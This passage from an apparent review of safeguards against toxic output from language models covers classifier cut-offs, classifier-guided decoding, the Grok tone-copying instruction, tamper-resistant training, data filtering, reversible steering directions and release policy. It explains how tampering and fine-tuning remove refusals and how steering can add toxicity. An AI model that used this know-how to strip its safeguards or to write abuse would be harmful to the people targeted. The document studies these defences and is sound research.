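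False alarms are the main drawback of this safeguard, and they affect some groups more than others. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including a statement by someone glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues trace the problem to their choice of cut-offs, which gave the best overall F1. The problem did not appear with the original study's cut-offs. A platform that chooses cut-offs by overall F1 could therefore silence one group without noticing.

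HateBench covers hatred of groups, so its results are limited evidence of how well detectors catch personal abuse such as "Shame on you for bringing it up". They are also limited evidence for veiled insults, most of which OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective missed in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

An operator can also use a classifier to guide a model away from toxic text instead of blocking it afterwards. Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method with RAD, an older method that uses a trained scoring model to change word probabilities. On GPT-2 Large, with almost the same fluency, 12% of provocative prompts led to at least one toxic continuation with RAD, compared with 0.3% with the new method.

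The comparison is biased toward the new method, which kept adjusting the prompt until Perspective's score fell below 0.5, the same threshold that defined a toxic continuation. The new method still did better when Detoxify did the final scoring. It is slower, though, taking roughly nine seconds for the whole process compared with about one for RAD.

Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of December. It stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Detoxify's scores suggest that a free detector that runs on the user's own hardware could replace Perspective with little loss of accuracy on this kind of text, though platforms would have to choose their cut-offs again.

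### Operators' instructions and legal responsibility

Refusal training and classifiers are designed for operators who want polite output. An operator can undermine them with an instruction that makes the model copy its users' tone, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025. Testing such an instruction before release is an obvious precaution, but the tests that xAI described came only after the damage was done.

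A useful test would run the same posts with and without the instruction and compare the toxicity of the replies. Some posts would have to be hostile, because an instruction to match the user's tone looks harmless when the user is friendly. The test would also need long threads, in which the model's earlier replies become part of its input. This would take little work, since the operator already has the model and can score replies automatically. No operator appears to have published results from such tests, so it is unclear how many failures they would catch. They would not stop a person who writes the instruction in order to get hostile replies.

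Courts may give operators a stronger reason to test. Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly responsible.

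By the same reasoning, a court could hold an operator responsible for an abusive reply that its chatbot posts in public. But the Munich case concerned false statements about businesses, and many insults make no factual claim that a court could find false. The reasoning also applies only when there is an operator. If someone generates abuse with a private model and posts it, any legal claim would be against that person, just as if no model had been involved.

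### Training meant to survive tampering

An open-weight model has no operator, so its developer can only build protection into the parameters. One approach is to train refusals so that later modification doesn't remove them. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of further training. But *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review reporting that the best methods withstood at most several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

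Hossain and colleagues ran a larger test on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. They modified each model in nine ways and measured how specific and convincing its answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker.

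Tampering could push every model's score above 0.74, including the five with defences. The most effective defence, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model to resist it. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with undefended Llama, but it cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

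Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, with similar results. Defences did better against a much weaker form of tampering. Under this weak attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only to 0.41. Another defence, CRL, gave some protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. This is still useful, because many people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it abusive.

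These scores cover harmful requests in general, and the test did not measure toxicity separately. There is little reason to expect the safeguards to work better against abusive text. Tampering can damage the knowledge a model needs to answer a dangerous technical question convincingly, but a model needs almost no knowledge to write an insult.

### Filtering the training data

The other approach is to keep the unwanted material out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They first searched the training documents for suspicious terms, and more than 90% passed without needing further checks. In one version, they then used a small classifier on some of the flagged documents to choose which to remove. In a stricter version, they removed every flagged document.

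O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and then tried to teach them the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. More than a year later, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard for open weights, and the wider problem as unsolved.

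This success probably would not carry over to toxicity. Dangerous biology is a large body of specialised knowledge, so a model that was not trained on it has a lot to learn. Abuse mostly combines ordinary language with a small vocabulary of insults, which a few hundred comments could supply. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A user does the same with toxicity by including a few hostile example texts.

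To test the effect of toxic training data, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Each version received the same amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The table compares the version trained without 4chan text with the one in which it made up 10% of the data. Perspective scored the models' continuations of prompts from two standard collections on a scale from 0 to 100.

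| Training data | Later detoxification | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Clean | Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak activation steering | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 10% from 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 |

Filtering the web text used for training made the untreated model less toxic, but a score of 41.4 is far from harmless. Many of the prompts are hostile, and even a model trained on clean text tends to continue in the same tone. The filter also lets some abuse through.

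After detoxification, the order reversed, and the model that had seen 4chan became the less toxic of the two. Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

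Entanglement measures how much a concept shares its direction with other concepts, from 0 if it has a direction to itself to 1 if it shares one completely. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. If toxicity has a clearer direction, steering can reduce toxic output with less effect on the model's other behaviour. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers recognised toxicity slightly better from the activations of the version trained on 4chan. The benefit peaked when toxic text made up about 10% of the data and shrank beyond that.

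The study did not test steering towards toxicity. A clearer toxicity direction should make that easier too, because the same arithmetic works with the sign reversed. Including some toxic text in the training data seems worthwhile for a closed model, which only the developer can steer. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the parameters can use the clearer direction to add or remove toxicity. Filtering out toxic text modestly reduces the toxicity of what the model writes by default, but it leaves the model less able to recognise toxic text and harder to detoxify.

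### What researchers release

Researchers who build a system that produces toxic text can choose to withhold parts of it, such as the trained editor or the set of toxic examples. Withholding them can only hinder people who need those parts, so it makes no difference to someone who asks a chat model to write abusive text.

Lyu and colleagues had the strictest safeguards of the projects covered here. They put their dialogues under a licence and did not publicly release their steering vectors. Becker and colleagues require people to request access to their code and data on Zenodo, a research repository. Biosecurity researchers also restrict access to data. For example, O'Brien and colleagues built their list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents that are available only to registered users.

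Requiring people to request access creates a record of who has the material and discourages casual misuse, but it cannot stop an approved user from sharing a copy. Withholding material also gives little protection if others can easily rebuild it. Lyu and colleagues calculated their toxicity direction from a public set of online comments, and anyone with an open-weight model could do the same.

Many papers only warn about misuse. In their ethics statement, Lee and colleagues list hateful content and toxic responses among the possible misuses of EdiText, but describe no measure to prevent them. Saglam and Kalogerias also discuss reversal in their impact statement without proposing a safeguard. The code for *ToxiGAN* is on GitHub, and its developers justify the system by saying that it improves hate speech classifiers.

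Withholding material makes a study harder to reproduce. The original HateBench study released its texts but not the code for its main framework, so Becker and colleagues had to reimplement it. They also had to contact the study's authors to learn which cut-offs it had used. These omissions may have had nothing to do with safety, but they made the results harder to check.

### Whether publishing a two-way editor adds risk

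Lee and colleagues trained EdiText to work in both directions and reported toxification as one of its main tasks. Whether this was irresponsible depends on what people could already do without EdiText.

The argument for publishing EdiText is that people can already use open models to produce more harmful text. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes hateful text when asked, Vicuna-13B usually produces a paraphrase when asked for a toxic one, and Hossain and colleagues got all 21 models they tested to comply with harmful requests. These models write fluently, while EdiText's more toxic rewrites are often garbled and keep little of the original wording. An attacker would have to collect thousands of examples and train the editor, and would still get lower-quality text. EdiText is also better at removing toxicity than adding it, and other researchers can't improve how it removes toxicity if the work stays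 private.

Unlike a chat model, an editor has no refusals to overcome and no operator who might notice a pattern of requests. It also lets the user set the strength of the edit, which suits someone who wants to process many messages in the same way. EdiText could run on very modest hardware, because it is even smaller than Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which failed at the same task.

The quality of the output may not stay low either. Lee and colleagues point out that quality depends on the underlying text generator, and that their editing method works with any generator of the same general type without extra training for editing. Anyone who trains a better generator on labelled toxic and non-toxic text would get better toxic rewrites from the published method.

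On present evidence, the EdiText paper itself adds little risk, because someone with the skill to reproduce it has easier ways to get hostile text. A trained model that makes messages toxic when the user changes a label would add more, because the user would need neither training data nor technical skill. Researchers could avoid much of that risk by releasing an editor that only detoxifies. The image-editing method behind EdiText needs a generator trained on examples with the desired property, so a detoxifier could in principle learn to write only non-toxic text. It would have no toxic label to select, and anyone who wanted it to make text toxic would have to retrain it on toxic examples.

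This judgement is based on comparing separate experiments. No one seems to have had EdiText and a current open model of about 8 billion parameters rewrite the same harmless passages, then asked people to rate the results for hostility, fluency and retention of the original content. If the open model clearly did better, the objection to publishing editors would be much weaker.

### How far each safeguard reaches

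In the table, "altered generation" covers methods that change word probabilities or activations while the model generates text. A "tuned model" is one that someone has trained further.

| Safeguard | Instruction to a chat model | Altered generation | Trained editor | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Strong in some families, weak in others | None in base models, uncertain in chat models | None | Often weakened, even by harmless data |
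| Output classifier | Catches much open hate where someone runs it | Same | Same | Same |
| Testing of tone-copying instructions | Helps on hosted chatbots, no published results | None | None | Helps only if an operator runs the model |
| Tamper-resistant training | Not its purpose | Little | None | Little against deliberate tampering, some against accidents |
| Filtering of toxic training data | Small reduction, which hostile examples may undo | Probably makes steering harder in both directions | None if the editor learns from its own toxic data | Untested for toxicity, probably easy to undo |
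| Withheld data, vectors or trained models | None | Little, since others can recalculate a direction | Raises the cost of building one | Raises the cost if similar data is scarce |
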